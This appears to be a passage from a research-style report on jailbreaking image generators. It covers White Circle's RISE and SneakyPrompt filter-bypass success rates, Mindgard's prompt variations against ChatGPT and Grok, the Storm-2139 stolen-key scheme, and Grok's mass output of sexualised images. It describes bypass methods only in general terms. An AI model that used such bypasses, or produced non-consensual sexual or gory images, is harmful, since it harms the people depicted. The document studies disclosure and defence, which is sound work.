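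Denis Shilov, founder of White Circle, complained to Ars Technica that AI companies test their own safety, publish their own results and set their own standards. Infobae's report on the interview adds Kharlapenko's point that there are no agreed minimum standards for testing image generators. White Circle's study has the same weakness, because the company wrote the criteria, labelled the pictures and reported its own tool's performance.

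### What White Circle said it would publish

Outsiders need the study's materials to check its results. Kharlapenko and colleagues promise to release the code for reproducing the experiments, their local test system, and the judging criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. They withhold the successful prompts, the strategies found using RISE and the unsafe pictures. They also withhold the judging criteria for hate and suicide, which they consider more open to misuse. White Circle planned to present the work in November at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and to publish the code so that developers could repeat the tests.

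This choice favours checking the result over limiting misuse. White Circle would release the search program but withhold the prompts, which go out of date soonest. Other researchers will benefit from being able to run the program against their own systems, but they won't be able to confirm the published rates by re-examining the original pictures.

The judging criteria may also help an attacker more than a written definition normally would. Kharlapenko and colleagues improved the older tools by giving them a better judge, so criteria for counting violations can also guide a search for them. This makes White Circle's caution about hate and suicide easier to understand, but the same reasoning seems to apply to the three sets of criteria it plans to release.

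Kharlapenko and colleagues write that they "coordinate with affected vendors before publication", but they don't name the companies or give dates. Infobae relays a looser account, in which White Circle shared its results with some AI laboratories through mutual contacts. According to Watson, OpenAI and Google did not initially answer Ars Technica's questions about the findings. An informal message may well reach the right engineer, but without a dated report and a reply, outsiders cannot tell whether the developers had time to act before the preprint appeared in September.

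## Whether publication helps people who want to misuse image generators

Abusers could read White Circle's preprint as easily as developers could when it appeared in September 2026. The harm this does depends on how much the preprint adds to what abusers could already do. Someone who makes a fake nude picture after reading an attack paper may have been able to make the same picture without it.

### Comparing a paper with the alternatives

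In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) address a related dispute over whether developers should let anyone download the weights of powerful AI models. They asked how much a release adds to the risk from closed models and older technology, which they call marginal risk. They found that existing research was too thin to answer this for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

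Their framework has six steps. The left column below follows the summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), and the right column adapts each step to a published attack on an image filter.

| Step for an open-weight model | Equivalent for a published attack |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Who wants which pictures, and how skilled are they? |
| Analyse the risk without open models | How easily can they get those pictures without the paper? |
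| Analyse existing defences | What do filters, account bans and the law already prevent? |
| Give evidence of the marginal risk | How many more pictures do people make because of the paper? |
| Assess how hard it is to defend against that risk | Can the developer block the method, and will the fix reach every copy? |
| State the uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the answer? |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing models with what is already available, but notes that even for open-weight models, most current evaluations do not do this systematically.

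A simple formula shows what such a comparison involves. Suppose a person can get the picture he wants by several routes, and route $i$ costs him effort $e_i$, counting time, money and the risk of getting caught. Without the paper, he takes the easiest route. If the paper gives him a new route with effort $e_p$, the effort it saves him is

$$u = \max\left(0,\ \min_i e_i - e_p\right)$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that published attack code takes three hours to get working, an open-weight model takes ten, and a website that undresses people in photographs takes five minutes. The code wouldn't help someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate, because the website is faster. For someone who wants a gory picture that no such website offers, the code saves seven hours compared with the open-weight model. If they are willing to spend three hours but not ten, they get the picture only because of the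 code. If they are willing to spend ten, they can get it either way, though they might use the time saved to make more.

How much a paper helps someone misuse an image generator depends on the kind of picture they want and on their skill, so a paper can add nothing for most abusers while helping a few a great deal.

### What people can use without a paper

The most obvious alternative to bypassing a filter is to use an open-weight model whose filter is missing or switched off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that people who want intimate images of others can sometimes bypass safeguards, but can also find tools that have none.

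People have also adapted open-weight models to depict particular individuals. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 such models available to download, most of them on the sharing site Civitai. Users had downloaded them just under 15 million times since November 2022. Of the more than 2,000 models the study analysed in detail, 96% targeted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with small followings. Civitai's terms prohibited non-consensual intimate images, but enforcement was poor.

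Those downloads don't measure the number of abusers or sexual images, since one person can download many models and some of the models may have had harmless uses. But many had descriptions or labels suggesting that their makers intended them for sexual content, and Hawkins and colleagues think they found only a fraction of what exists. Someone who downloads one of these models has no safety filter to defeat, so a paper about defeating filters doesn't help them.

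A model built to depict one celebrity is also no use to someone targeting a neighbour, and ordinary people are now common targets. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made sexual images on the message board 4chan, found that 55.78% of the people depicted were not celebrities. According to the study, earlier face-swapping tools required considerable technical skill.

"Nudify" services have largely removed that requirement. A user uploads a photograph of a clothed person and gets back a nude version. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, studied 20 popular, easy-to-find nudification websites. According to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*, a growing number can also turn a single photograph into a short explicit video, and they charge by subscription or sell credits.

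App stores offer similar tools. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* found that 18 of 46 apps tested from Apple's store and 20 of 49 from Google Play could digitally undress women. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* reports a separate test by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, in which 109 of 155 face-swapping apps produced non-consensual nudes. Both groups chose the kinds of apps they suspected, so these rates don't apply to app stores as a whole. But a would-be abuser would look for the same kinds of apps and would need only one that works.

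Someone who wants to misuse an image generator is unlikely to need a research paper to find a tool for it. 404 Media reports that Chiara Puglielli and Anne Craanen found simple web searches were the easiest way to reach such tools. Google, Yahoo and Bing each returned at least one result that led to them.

People also swap prompts for hosted services on social media, as they did with the joke prompt that Mindgard later studied. The Star's *Users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes, raising safety concerns* (2025) describes a Reddit thread, first reported by the magazine WIRED, in which people exchanged ways of getting Google's Gemini to change the clothing in photographs. One person posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked for a version showing her in a bikini. Another user made it, so the person who asked needed no technical knowledge.

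Nudify services and face-swapping apps are useful for making sexual pictures of real people but not for most violent or hateful scenes. Someone who wants violent or hateful images must use an open-weight model, find a hosted service with weak filters or get past the filters of a stricter one.

### The Storm-2139 case

In 2024 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 sold access to the company's image service, along with ways around its safeguards. Microsoft sued that December. According to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, the first complaint stayed under seal until mid-January 2025, and the amended version named some of the developers. The account below comes mainly from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), so it consists of one side's allegations.

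In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys, which work like passwords that one program sends to another, to make prohibited content. The group behind this had stolen keys from several customers. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) reports that members had also collected exposed customer credentials from public sources. They built software that used the stolen keys to send requests to Microsoft's version of DALL·E, then sold other people access along with detailed instructions. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities.

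Microsoft's amended complaint does not mention a research paper or a published red-teaming tool. Microsoft alleges that the defendants used their own software and their access to the service to work out how to get around its content controls. They did use an open-source package, but it was for building the web application where users entered their requests.

This suggests that capable abusers can manage without published research, though this group may have used it. Microsoft had little reason to check. Its legal claims concerned matters such as unauthorised access, stolen credentials and misuse of its trademark, and none depended on where the defendants had learned to defeat a filter.

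The case is better evidence of what abusers want. Open-weight models that could make sexual images were freely available in 2024, but these people stole access to a hosted service instead. Microsoft believes they did so at least partly to avoid paying for it. That explains why they stole the keys, but not why they preferred DALL·E to a free model. Some of them may simply have wanted a good image generator. Of the seven end users in the amended complaint, three gained access but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's terms.

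Ease of use also mattered. According to Microsoft, the software let "less sophisticated bad actors" use stolen keys without writing any code. The developers had already solved the difficult problems, so their customers could follow instructions. A research group that releases a finished tool might save abusers some of the same work, although they would still need their own access to the service.

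### Grok in January 2026

The largest recent episode of misuse required much less ingenuity. On 29 December 2025, X added a photo-editing feature to Grok. Users could ask Grok to edit a photograph, and the bot would post the result on X, according to Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit organisation, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualised.

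With a sample that large, random error changes the total by only about 1% either way. Classification is a bigger source of uncertainty, because CCDH used AI to help classify the images and "sexualised" covers much more than nudity. The estimate of 23,000 images of children is based on about 100 pictures in the sample, so random error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted 6,700 sexually suggestive or nude images an hour on 5 and 6 January, according to JCNET's *Além de Grok, ChatGPT também tira roupa de pessoas sem permissão* (2026). CCDH's total averages about 11,400 an hour over 11 days. The two studies covered different periods and may have used different definitions.

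Most of these users evidently didn't need a bypass, because Grok did what they asked. Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that xAI, the company behind Grok, had launched the tool without "appropriate safeguards from the outset", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some users may still have used tricks to get more explicit pictures, but attack research could have contributed very little to the surge in these images, because it began with plain requests.

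Like Grok, ChatGPT granted requests to put people in swimwear when JCNET's reporter tested it with photographs of himself and AI-made characters. OpenAI told him that it had recently relaxed some overly restrictive rules, including blocks on adults in swimwear in non-sexual settings.

In 2024, Google researchers found the same pattern across other kinds of AI misuse. They examined about 200 media reports of generative AI misuse, and nearly nine in ten cases involved people using a system's ordinary capabilities, according to 404 Media. Direct attacks on the models were rare. Press reports probably undercount skilled attackers, who have more reason to hide and may be better at it.

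The Grok episode also weakens a common argument for publishing, that a new method can't matter much when abusers already have others. Nudify websites had been available for years before Grok's editing feature arrived, yet people made millions of sexualised images within days of getting a tool that was free, quick and built into a site they already used.

People also made fewer revealing images with Grok when it became harder. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of a sample of Grok's images from late December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, after X added restrictions, the share had fallen below 10%. Some users may have moved to Grok's own website and app, which remained more permissive, but the fall in public images is still consistent with a modest obstacle deterring many people.

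An attack paper is much harder to use than a one-click button, so it would not have an effect on this scale. But if ease of use matters this much, publishing an attack could do real harm by making a hosted service easier to abuse, even though more harmful tools already exist elsewhere.

### Why people make these pictures

How well a small obstacle deters people depends on how strongly they want the pictures. Rebecca Umbach, a researcher at Google, and her colleagues surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.2% of them admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share AI-made sexual images of someone without consent.

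The rate was 6.1% in Britain, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States, with about 2,400 respondents in each country. The plain average of the three rates is 4.1%, so the overall figure is presumably weighted towards the United States because of its population. The rates imply fewer than 300 perpetrators in the sample, including some who had shared or threatened to share images but not made any.

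Those who had made images most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. Infobae gives figures from a study that Google released in July 2026, which covered the same three countries and is probably the same survey. About a third of the people who had made AI nudes said they were experimenting, and 20% said they did it for fun or as a joke. Hedrih's account also includes more determined people, with 22% of creators wanting to destroy the target's reputation and 12% wanting money.

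According to Infobae, the July study concluded that mandatory safeguards could act as a technical barrier and deter some of this abuse. That is plausible given the motives, since a man trying out a new feature may well stop if his request is blocked, while someone bent on revenge is more likely to look for another tool. But the survey asked people about their reasons and did not compare services with and without safeguards, so it can't show how many would have stopped.

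Self-reports also have limits when the behaviour is shameful and often illegal. Respondents who had shared fakes named men as the targets more often (56%) than women (41%). This is surprising because Hawkins and colleagues found that 96% of the models they examined targeted women. People who share a picture with friends as a joke may choose different targets from those who download models, or some respondents may not have answered honestly.

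If casual users are as common as the survey suggests, academic papers are unlikely to reach most of them. A person who makes a fake nude out of curiosity will not usually read a conference paper, rebuild its method and pay for hundreds of requests, but he might use a website that somebody else built with that method. The risk that publication helps these users is mostly indirect and depends on whether a more capable person turns the research into a service.

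Another small study supports the idea that availability matters. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn et al. (2025) interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia. They stress how easily people can make sexualized deepfakes and recommend international action on the tools, searches for them and advertisements. The study can describe motives and methods, but 10 perpetrators are too few to show how common these are.

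### Reasons to think publication still helps

Compared with open-weight models, hosted services can give abusers better pictures, simpler editing or a way to work without a powerful computer. People who would find an open-weight model too slow or difficult might use a leading commercial service if they could get past its safeguards. Several older published methods fail on current services, so they may help abusers little, but a new method that works on those services could help them more.

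Automation may extend that help to less skilled people. The attacking part of RISE uses a version of the language model Qwen that anyone can download, according to Infobae. An attacker would then need only the search program, which White Circle planned to publish. Its release would add little if other people could easily have written it, but would help people without the necessary expertise if it was hard to write.

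Someone using a ready-made tool could still have their account banned. Storm-2139 avoided some of this risk by using other people's credentials, which most casual users don't have.

The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence than it may appear. Someone who uses a paper to make a fake sexual picture has no reason to say so, and investigators looking for the person responsible may never ask what that person read. Infobae notes that people often share such images in direct messages or keep them in private cloud storage, so many cases are never discovered.

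Bayes' rule shows how little a silent record can prove. Suppose that, before reading a case file, an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that published research helped the offender. Suppose also that if research did help, the file would mention it with probability $d$, and that it would never mention it otherwise. If the file is silent, the chance that research helped becomes

$$\frac{0.5(1-d)}{0.5(1-d)+0.5} = \frac{1-d}{2-d}$$

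If investigators would notice the influence of published research only one time in ten, the fact that they didn't mention it lowers the chance of that influence from 50% to about 47%, compared with about 9% if they would notice nine times in ten. The Storm-2139 complaint is probably closer to one in ten, since Microsoft was not trying to trace the source of the method. The evidence from Grok is much stronger because it doesn't depend on what investigators left unmentioned. Users could get the pictures by asking, so research isn't needed to explain the misuse.

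A lack of detected misuse could mean that misuse is covert or that there is none, so it doesn't prove that misuse is common. People who claim that papers cause substantial harm also need evidence, and the cases above don't provide it.

Developers of hosted services could do much to settle the question by counting the requests that resemble a published attack in the weeks before and after its release, and checking how many came from new or previously harmless accounts. A sharp rise would suggest that publication had helped abusers, though some of the requests would come from researchers repeating the test. No rise would be reassuring, unless abusers had altered the method so much that developers didn't recognize it. Researchers could also run a controlled trial in which some volunteers get the paper and others only a search engine, using a harmless blocked subject instead of a sexual one.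 The trial would show whether a paper can help beginners, but not whether real abusers read it.

### Open-weight models, hosted services and working code

For open-weight models, publishing an attack on a safety filter probably adds very little, because users can already run the models without the filter. An attack on concept removal could help somewhat more if the edited model makes much better pictures than any unedited one. At present, a person who wants sexual images can usually choose a model that still has the concept. Publishing such attacks would help more if the best open-weight models came with removal that was hard to undo and the older models fell far behind in quality.

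Publishing attacks on hosted services could help some abusers, but nobody has measured how many. Those most likely to benefit have moderate skill and want a picture that the free tools make badly. A paper that describes a method in general terms would probably be little help to someone who only wants a fake nude, since nudify services are easier to use. It could be more help to someone who wants realistic violent or hateful pictures, for which those services are no substitute. Storm-2139 is a reason to take abusers' demand for hosted services seriously, though its members apparently found their own way past the safeguards.

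Working code carries the most risk, particularly if it is easy to run and succeeds against a current hosted service. It helps beginners most, and one capable person can turn it into a service for many others. Code that takes technical skill, a paid account and hundreds of blocked requests to use will help far fewer people than a simple website. If an AI coding assistant can write the code, withholding it protects people only if the written description also leaves out details the assistant needs.

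## Whether developers fix reported weaknesses and whether the fixes last

An attack paper can protect people only if somebody acts on it. Developers often do, but a company that says it has fixed a weakness may only have blocked the prompts in the report. Blocking the whole class of similar prompts is much harder. A company can also retire a hosted model, which ends the problem on its own servers, but it cannot change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

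Press reports seldom distinguish between blocking a few prompts and blocking the whole class of attack, because the two look the same to anyone who only retries the old prompts.

### SneakyPrompt and its two targets

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) describes a red-teaming tool that automatically searches for prompts that get past safety filters. The first version of the paper came out in May 2023, when the code was already public. The researchers, from Johns Hopkins and Duke universities, tested the tool on DALL·E 2, a hosted service, and on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model to which they attached six filters. The tool got past DALL·E 2's filter 57.15% of the time and needed about 24 requests on average. Against the six Stable Diffusion filters, its average success rate was 96.37%, with about 15 requests.

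When Yang and colleagues reused the successful prompts, all of them still worked on DALL·E 2, compared with 69.35% on Stable Diffusion with its original filter. A list of prompts that worked on DALL·E 2 would therefore have been very useful to an abuser as long as OpenAI left the filter unchanged.

OpenAI may have acted on the weakness quickly. According to MIT Technology Review's *Text-to-image AI models can be tricked into generating disturbing images* (2023), published on 17 November, OpenAI and Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, knew of the findings by then, and the prompts no longer produced prohibited images on DALL·E 2. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was still vulnerable, and anyone could still download SneakyPrompt. OpenAI declined to comment. Stability AI said it was working with the researchers on better defences for its upcoming models. Those defences would not protect the copies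 of version 1.4 already in circulation.

The old prompts no longer worked, which shows that OpenAI's service had changed, but not whether a search for new ones would have succeeded. As one defence, Yang and colleagues had suggested training the filter on the prompts that got past it, but they warned that an attacker might still find others.

In White Circle's 2026 re-tests, SneakyPrompt never succeeded on DALL·E 3, which suggests that OpenAI's newer service could resist the tool itself and not just the prompts it had found earlier. The re-tests don't show what OpenAI did to DALL·E 2 in 2023, since DALL·E 3 is a different model. White Circle's own tool, which uses a different search method, did get past DALL·E 3.

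Stability AI's later models also remain vulnerable to this class of attack. In March 2026 *JANUS* reported a new attack that raised the best success rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo from 25.30% to 43.15% and also worked on commercial models.

### Two reports about ChatGPT

The order of events is clearer in Mindgard's dealings with OpenAI in 2026. In January, Mindgard reported a way to make ChatGPT produce sexual images, including images of real people. OpenAI replied before Mindgard published in February. *Bypassing Image Safeguards in ChatGPT* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had implemented a fix and that "it should no longer be possible to generate these types of images". If that was true, the weakness was fixed before it was made public, as supporters of coordinated disclosure intend.

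By June, however, Mindgard had found another way to make nude fakes of real people, according to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), which summarises a BBC investigation. The second method may have exploited a different fault, so OpenAI could have repaired the first one completely and still left people exposed to the same harm.

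The BBC mainly reported on a separate problem. A joke prompt had spread on X, and in early May Mindgard found that a slightly altered version made ChatGPT produce gory and sexual images, although it didn't ask for them. Mindgard told OpenAI that month and received an automated reply. It believes OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but small changes to the wording defeated the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company announced additional safeguards "against this type of prompt". Mindgard said further small changes still worked.

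The Indian Express reports that OpenAI was also working on the underlying behaviour that had made the prompt effective. Such a change could stop many variations at once, including ones nobody has reported. But in July, Mindgard wrote in *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* that it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix. Its follow-up test had produced the same behaviour with only minor variations. Mindgard inferred that OpenAI had added a fairly simple classifier and left the model's tendencies unchanged. That is an outsider's guess, since a sophisticated classifier that failed would look much the same.

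Mindgard sells this kind of testing, and its July post invites companies with an AI product "going live" to get in touch. The post includes images but no count of attempts, so readers can't tell how often the variations worked. The claim that the later fixes failed relies mainly on Mindgard's own account, but the original failure is better supported. The BBC reviewed examples of the images, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images* reports, and OpenAI didn't dispute that its safeguards needed strengthening.

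### The same prompt on Grok

On 11 June 2026 Mindgard found that the prompt also worked on Grok. It reported the problem the next day, got an automated reply, and published on 14 July, 32 days after the report. Its post mentions no other response. SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, did not answer questions from Axios for the article *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

Mindgard gave Axios a video of the prompt working the previous weekend, but when Axios tried it, Grok repeatedly refused. SpaceXAI might have changed something in the meantime. Mindgard's explanation was that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, which is plausible because these systems respond differently each time. Suppose that one attempt in 20 works. The chance of ten refusals in a row is then

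$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

so a journalist who tried ten times would probably see nothing but refusals, even if nobody had fixed anything. To be reasonably sure that a prompt has stopped working takes many more attempts. If it used to succeed with probability $q$, the number of consecutive refusals needed to leave only a 5% chance of a false reassurance is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

The formula gives 59 attempts for a prompt that worked one time in 20 and 299 for one that worked one time in 100, assuming that the attempts are independent. Developers face the same problem when they test a repair, but they can easily run hundreds of attempts without getting their accounts banned.

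It is also unclear how much of this SpaceXAI would consider a fault. Grok's terms of service warn users that some features or suggestive language may lead to sexual or violent output. A developer that has never promised to block such images can dismiss a report about them without admitting a fault. Dismissing a report about fake sexual images of real people would be much harder to defend. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios that the technique could be adapted to make such images.

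### Retiring a model

DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 were due to shut down on 12 May 2026. Retiring a hosted model is more thorough than any patch, because it also removes weaknesses that nobody has found. But this works only if every company that hosts the model withdraws it, and Microsoft also ran a version of DALL·E for its own customers.

A model's retirement is weak evidence of how a company responds to researchers. Companies replace old models for commercial reasons, and by 2026 OpenAI had much better image generators to sell. Users of a retired model then move to a successor, which may have its own weaknesses. In White Circle's tests, the newer OpenAI and Google models did worse than their predecessors.

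A shutdown also makes earlier findings harder to check. White Circle's paper came out in September 2026, and its most widely quoted result concerns DALL·E 3. If OpenAI kept to its shutdown timetable, by then other researchers could no longer repeat that test on OpenAI's service, and few people could still misuse the model. Nobody can now run SneakyPrompt on the November 2023 version of DALL·E 2 to find out how complete the fix was.

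Open-weight models have no equivalent, so White Circle's perfect score with a three-year-old attack on an old open model is what one would expect.

### Attacks and defences in concept removal

Research on concept removal gives a longer record, although most of it is from the laboratory. The erasure method ESD came out in 2023, and by the end of that year Pham et al. and Hsu et al. had both published attacks that worked on it.

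Later defences took account of such attacks. R.A.C.E., a 2024 method, trains the edited model to resist hostile inputs. TRCE, from 2025, was designed to cover more than the keywords that earlier methods targeted. In 2026 Komaei Koma and colleagues reported that erased content could still be recovered.

Newer methods do not always resist attacks better than older ones. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested ESD and two newer methods, MACE and Receler, against the Ring-A-Bell attack. MACE resisted it far better than ESD did, but Receler did even worse than ESD.

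MACE appeared after Ring-A-Bell, so its developers could have known about that attack when they designed it, which gives MACE an advantage against it. Attacks that appear after MACE are a better test. If each new defence stops only earlier attacks, published results will keep improving without making the people who rely on the models any safer from a determined attacker.

Even a durable defence would help only if developers built it into new releases and users switched to them. People who want prohibited images have the least reason to switch.

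### Whether publication caused the fixes

A repair that follows publication is not necessarily a result of it. Adversa AI, a security company, wrote that OpenAI had "already updated DALL-E 2 to resist such manipulations", and presented this as part of the companies' response to SneakyPrompt. MIT Technology Review had reported only that the prompts no longer worked. OpenAI may well have changed the filter because of the research, but it had declined to comment, and the prompts could have stopped working for other reasons.

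| Weakness | Told the developer | Went public | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt on DALL·E 2 | 2023 | May 2023 | The old prompts had stopped working by November |
| SneakyPrompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2023 | May 2023 | The model was still vulnerable in November |
| Sexual images of real people on ChatGPT | 28 January 2026 | 19 February 2026 | OpenAI announced a fix before publication; Mindgard had another method by June |
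| Altered joke prompt on ChatGPT | May 2026 | June 2026 | OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC made contact; Mindgard reported that variations still worked |
| The same prompt on Grok | 12 June 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Mindgard and Axios got different results |

Six months passed between the first SneakyPrompt paper and MIT Technology Review's article. Suppose that OpenAI updated its filters once a month for its own reasons, and that each update had a 20% chance of disabling a given prompt by accident. The chance that the prompt would have stopped working within six months, even if nobody at OpenAI had heard of the research, is

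$$1 - 0.8^6 \approx 0.74$$

These figures are invented, but they show how weak the evidence is. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI had responded to the research should raise that only to about 57% on learning that the prompt had failed. If the prompt had failed in the first week, an accident would have been much less likely (about 5%), and the observer would have had much better reason to credit the paper. Outsiders would therefore learn much more from the exact date of the change than from knowing only that it happened.

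The order of events is clearer in the January case, where OpenAI announced its fix before Mindgard published. Publication can't have caused the fix, but the prospect of it might have, since OpenAI knew that Mindgard intended to publish and even supplied a statement for the press. That would fit Schneier's view that private warnings work because of the threat of publication. But OpenAI also had another reason to hurry, because that same month the scandal over Grok's sexualised images had politicians and regulators asking what image generators could do to photographs of real people.

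The joke prompt is the best evidence that publicity prompts fixes. Mindgard says a private report led only to an automated reply and a weak block, and that further safeguards followed because of questions from the BBC. But the original prompt was already popular on X, and OpenAI said it had acted "after investigating this trend", so it may have been preparing the safeguards anyway.

If the BBC's questions did make the difference, press attention can get a company to respond without full disclosure. OpenAI responded to journalists who had seen examples and were about to publish a story, and nobody had to release a tool or a list of working prompts. If Mindgard is right, the extra pressure produced another incomplete fix, so publicity may make a company act sooner without making it solve the problem.

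Even comparing many cases would not necessarily show whether publication affects repairs. Researchers who practise coordinated disclosure often publish after a repair, so developers can seem to fix published weaknesses reliably. Other researchers publish because a company has ignored them, which can make developers seem neglectful. Either pattern could appear even if publication had no effect on repairs.

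A researcher could get better evidence by running the same prompts every day, starting before the private report and continuing for months after publication. A sudden change after the report, a journalist's inquiry or publication would point to a likely cause. She could also test a second group of similar prompts without reporting them. If only the reported prompts stopped working, the developer had probably blocked them individually. If both groups stopped working on the same day, the developer had made a broader change, though possibly for unrelated reasons. The researcher would be knowingly leaving part of a weakness unreported, so she should hand over the second group as soon as she had her answer.

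### Measuring whether a fix lasts

The same records could show how broadly a fix works. The invented figures below give the share of attempts that produce a prohibited image after each of three possible developer responses.

| Developer's response | Reported prompts | Small variations | New search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Block on the reported prompts | 0% | 55% | 58% |
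| Closure of the class | 0% | 1% | 2% |

MIT Technology Review's finding about DALL·E 2 belongs in the first column of figures, where a narrow block and a thorough repair give the same result. Mindgard's complaint about ChatGPT belongs in the second. White Circle's rate of zero for SneakyPrompt on DALL·E 3 belongs in the third, but it covers only one search tool. A convincing claim that a developer had fixed a whole class of weaknesses would need low rates in all three columns, preferably from several tools.

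A repair can be bad even if it gives a low attack success rate. A filter that refuses every request has a rate of zero but is useless, so the test should also count how many harmless requests the service blocks. A repair that blocks many of them may not last, even if it improves safety, because developers respond to complaints about excessive blocking, as OpenAI did when it relaxed its rules on swimwear.

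The effort an attack requires is another useful measure. SneakyPrompt bypassed a simple word-matching filter every time, with an average of 2.26 requests. Against a filter that used a trained text classifier, it succeeded 78.84% of the time and needed an average of 19.65 requests. The better filter still failed most of the time, but it made the attacker send almost nine times as many requests, which gives a hosted service more chances to notice and suspend the account. If each round of attacks and repairs multiplied the effort like this, hosted services would be making real progress, but open-weight models would benefit much less.

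Published success rates can't show whether that has happened. SneakyPrompt's 96.37% in 2023 and the 43.15% in *JANUS* come from tests that used different models and different ways of counting, so the gap between them isn't evidence that Stable Diffusion has become safer. In a shared test of old and new defences, the most informative results would come from attacks that appeared after each defence, because its inventors could not have prepared for them. If defences from 2025 withstood attacks from 2026 better than defences from 2023 withstood attacks from 2024, that would be good evidence of progress.

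Hosted services also need retesting whenever the model changes. OpenAI built the main safeguards of ChatGPT Images 2.5 on the same foundations as those of Images 2.0, with additions for new risks. Reusing safeguards this way can carry over both repairs and weaknesses, and a new model may respond to an old prompt in ways the previous safeguards were not designed to handle. If developers published the results of the periodic retests that Cattell and colleagues propose, outsiders could see how often old faults come back, and the old prompts could stay private.

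## Whether researchers can lawfully test and safely report

Researchers who want to warn a developer about a weakness need a way to report it and permission to run the test that reveals it, but many AI companies offer neither. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting a weakness and only 18% mentioned weaknesses specific to AI.

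### What AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues merged product lists from Gartner, a technology research company, into one list of vendors that build large models, applications based on those models, or tools for training them. For each vendor, they checked the main bounty platforms, the standard file where websites publish a security contact, web search results and the vendor's own site.

The researchers found that 40% of the vendors paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 (8%) gave only a contact address. They could find no reporting channel for the remaining 96. A few of those vendors may have had one, but an outsider trying to report a weakness would probably have missed it too.

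The companies that make large models did much better. Only 8% of them lacked a reporting channel, and about half mentioned AI weaknesses. The 36% figure therefore overstates how hard it is to contact the developer of a leading image generator. However, the developer may not accept reports about prohibited pictures. The table shows how often the policies listed some common types of weakness as in or out of scope.

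| Type of weakness | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by studying its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Hijacking a model with planted instructions | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

These numbers count only explicit mentions. At most 10 of the 264 vendors expressly invited reports of harmful output, which includes text as well as pictures. Others may accept such reports without saying so. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had fixed some AI weaknesses even though its policy didn't mention them. But a researcher can't know in advance how a company will react if its policy doesn't mention AI weaknesses.

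Vendors that excluded AI weaknesses most often said that the behaviour was expected or that nobody had shown a real security impact. Google says in its policy that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is reasonable when a user has persuaded a chatbot to swear at him, but it poorly describes a fake nude picture, which harms someone outside the session.

Piao and colleagues acknowledge the case for the vendors' position by comparing image generators to spell-checkers. A spell-checker will correct the spelling in an abusive letter, and nobody could report that as a bug. If an image generator is a general tool in the same sense, a prohibited picture is misuse of the product, not a fault in it. But OpenAI claims to block prohibited pictures, and spell-checker makers make no such claim about abusive letters.

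The survey covers companies' written policies as of August 2025, and these were changing fast. At least 20 of the companies had revised their treatment of AI in 2024. The survey also can't show what happens to a report after someone sends it.

Fewer vendors offered researchers legal protection than gave them a contact for reports. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that didn't mention it. Safe harbour is a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban researchers who test in good faith and keep to set rules. In total, roughly 54 companies, or a fifth of all the vendors, offered it.

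### How OpenAI, Google and Microsoft treat harmful images

OpenAI runs two public bounty programmes. Its security programme's rules on Bugcrowd put anything about the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless it also has a security impact. OpenAI says such problems are not separate bugs that can be fixed directly. It asks researchers to report them through a different form, and it does not pay for those reports.

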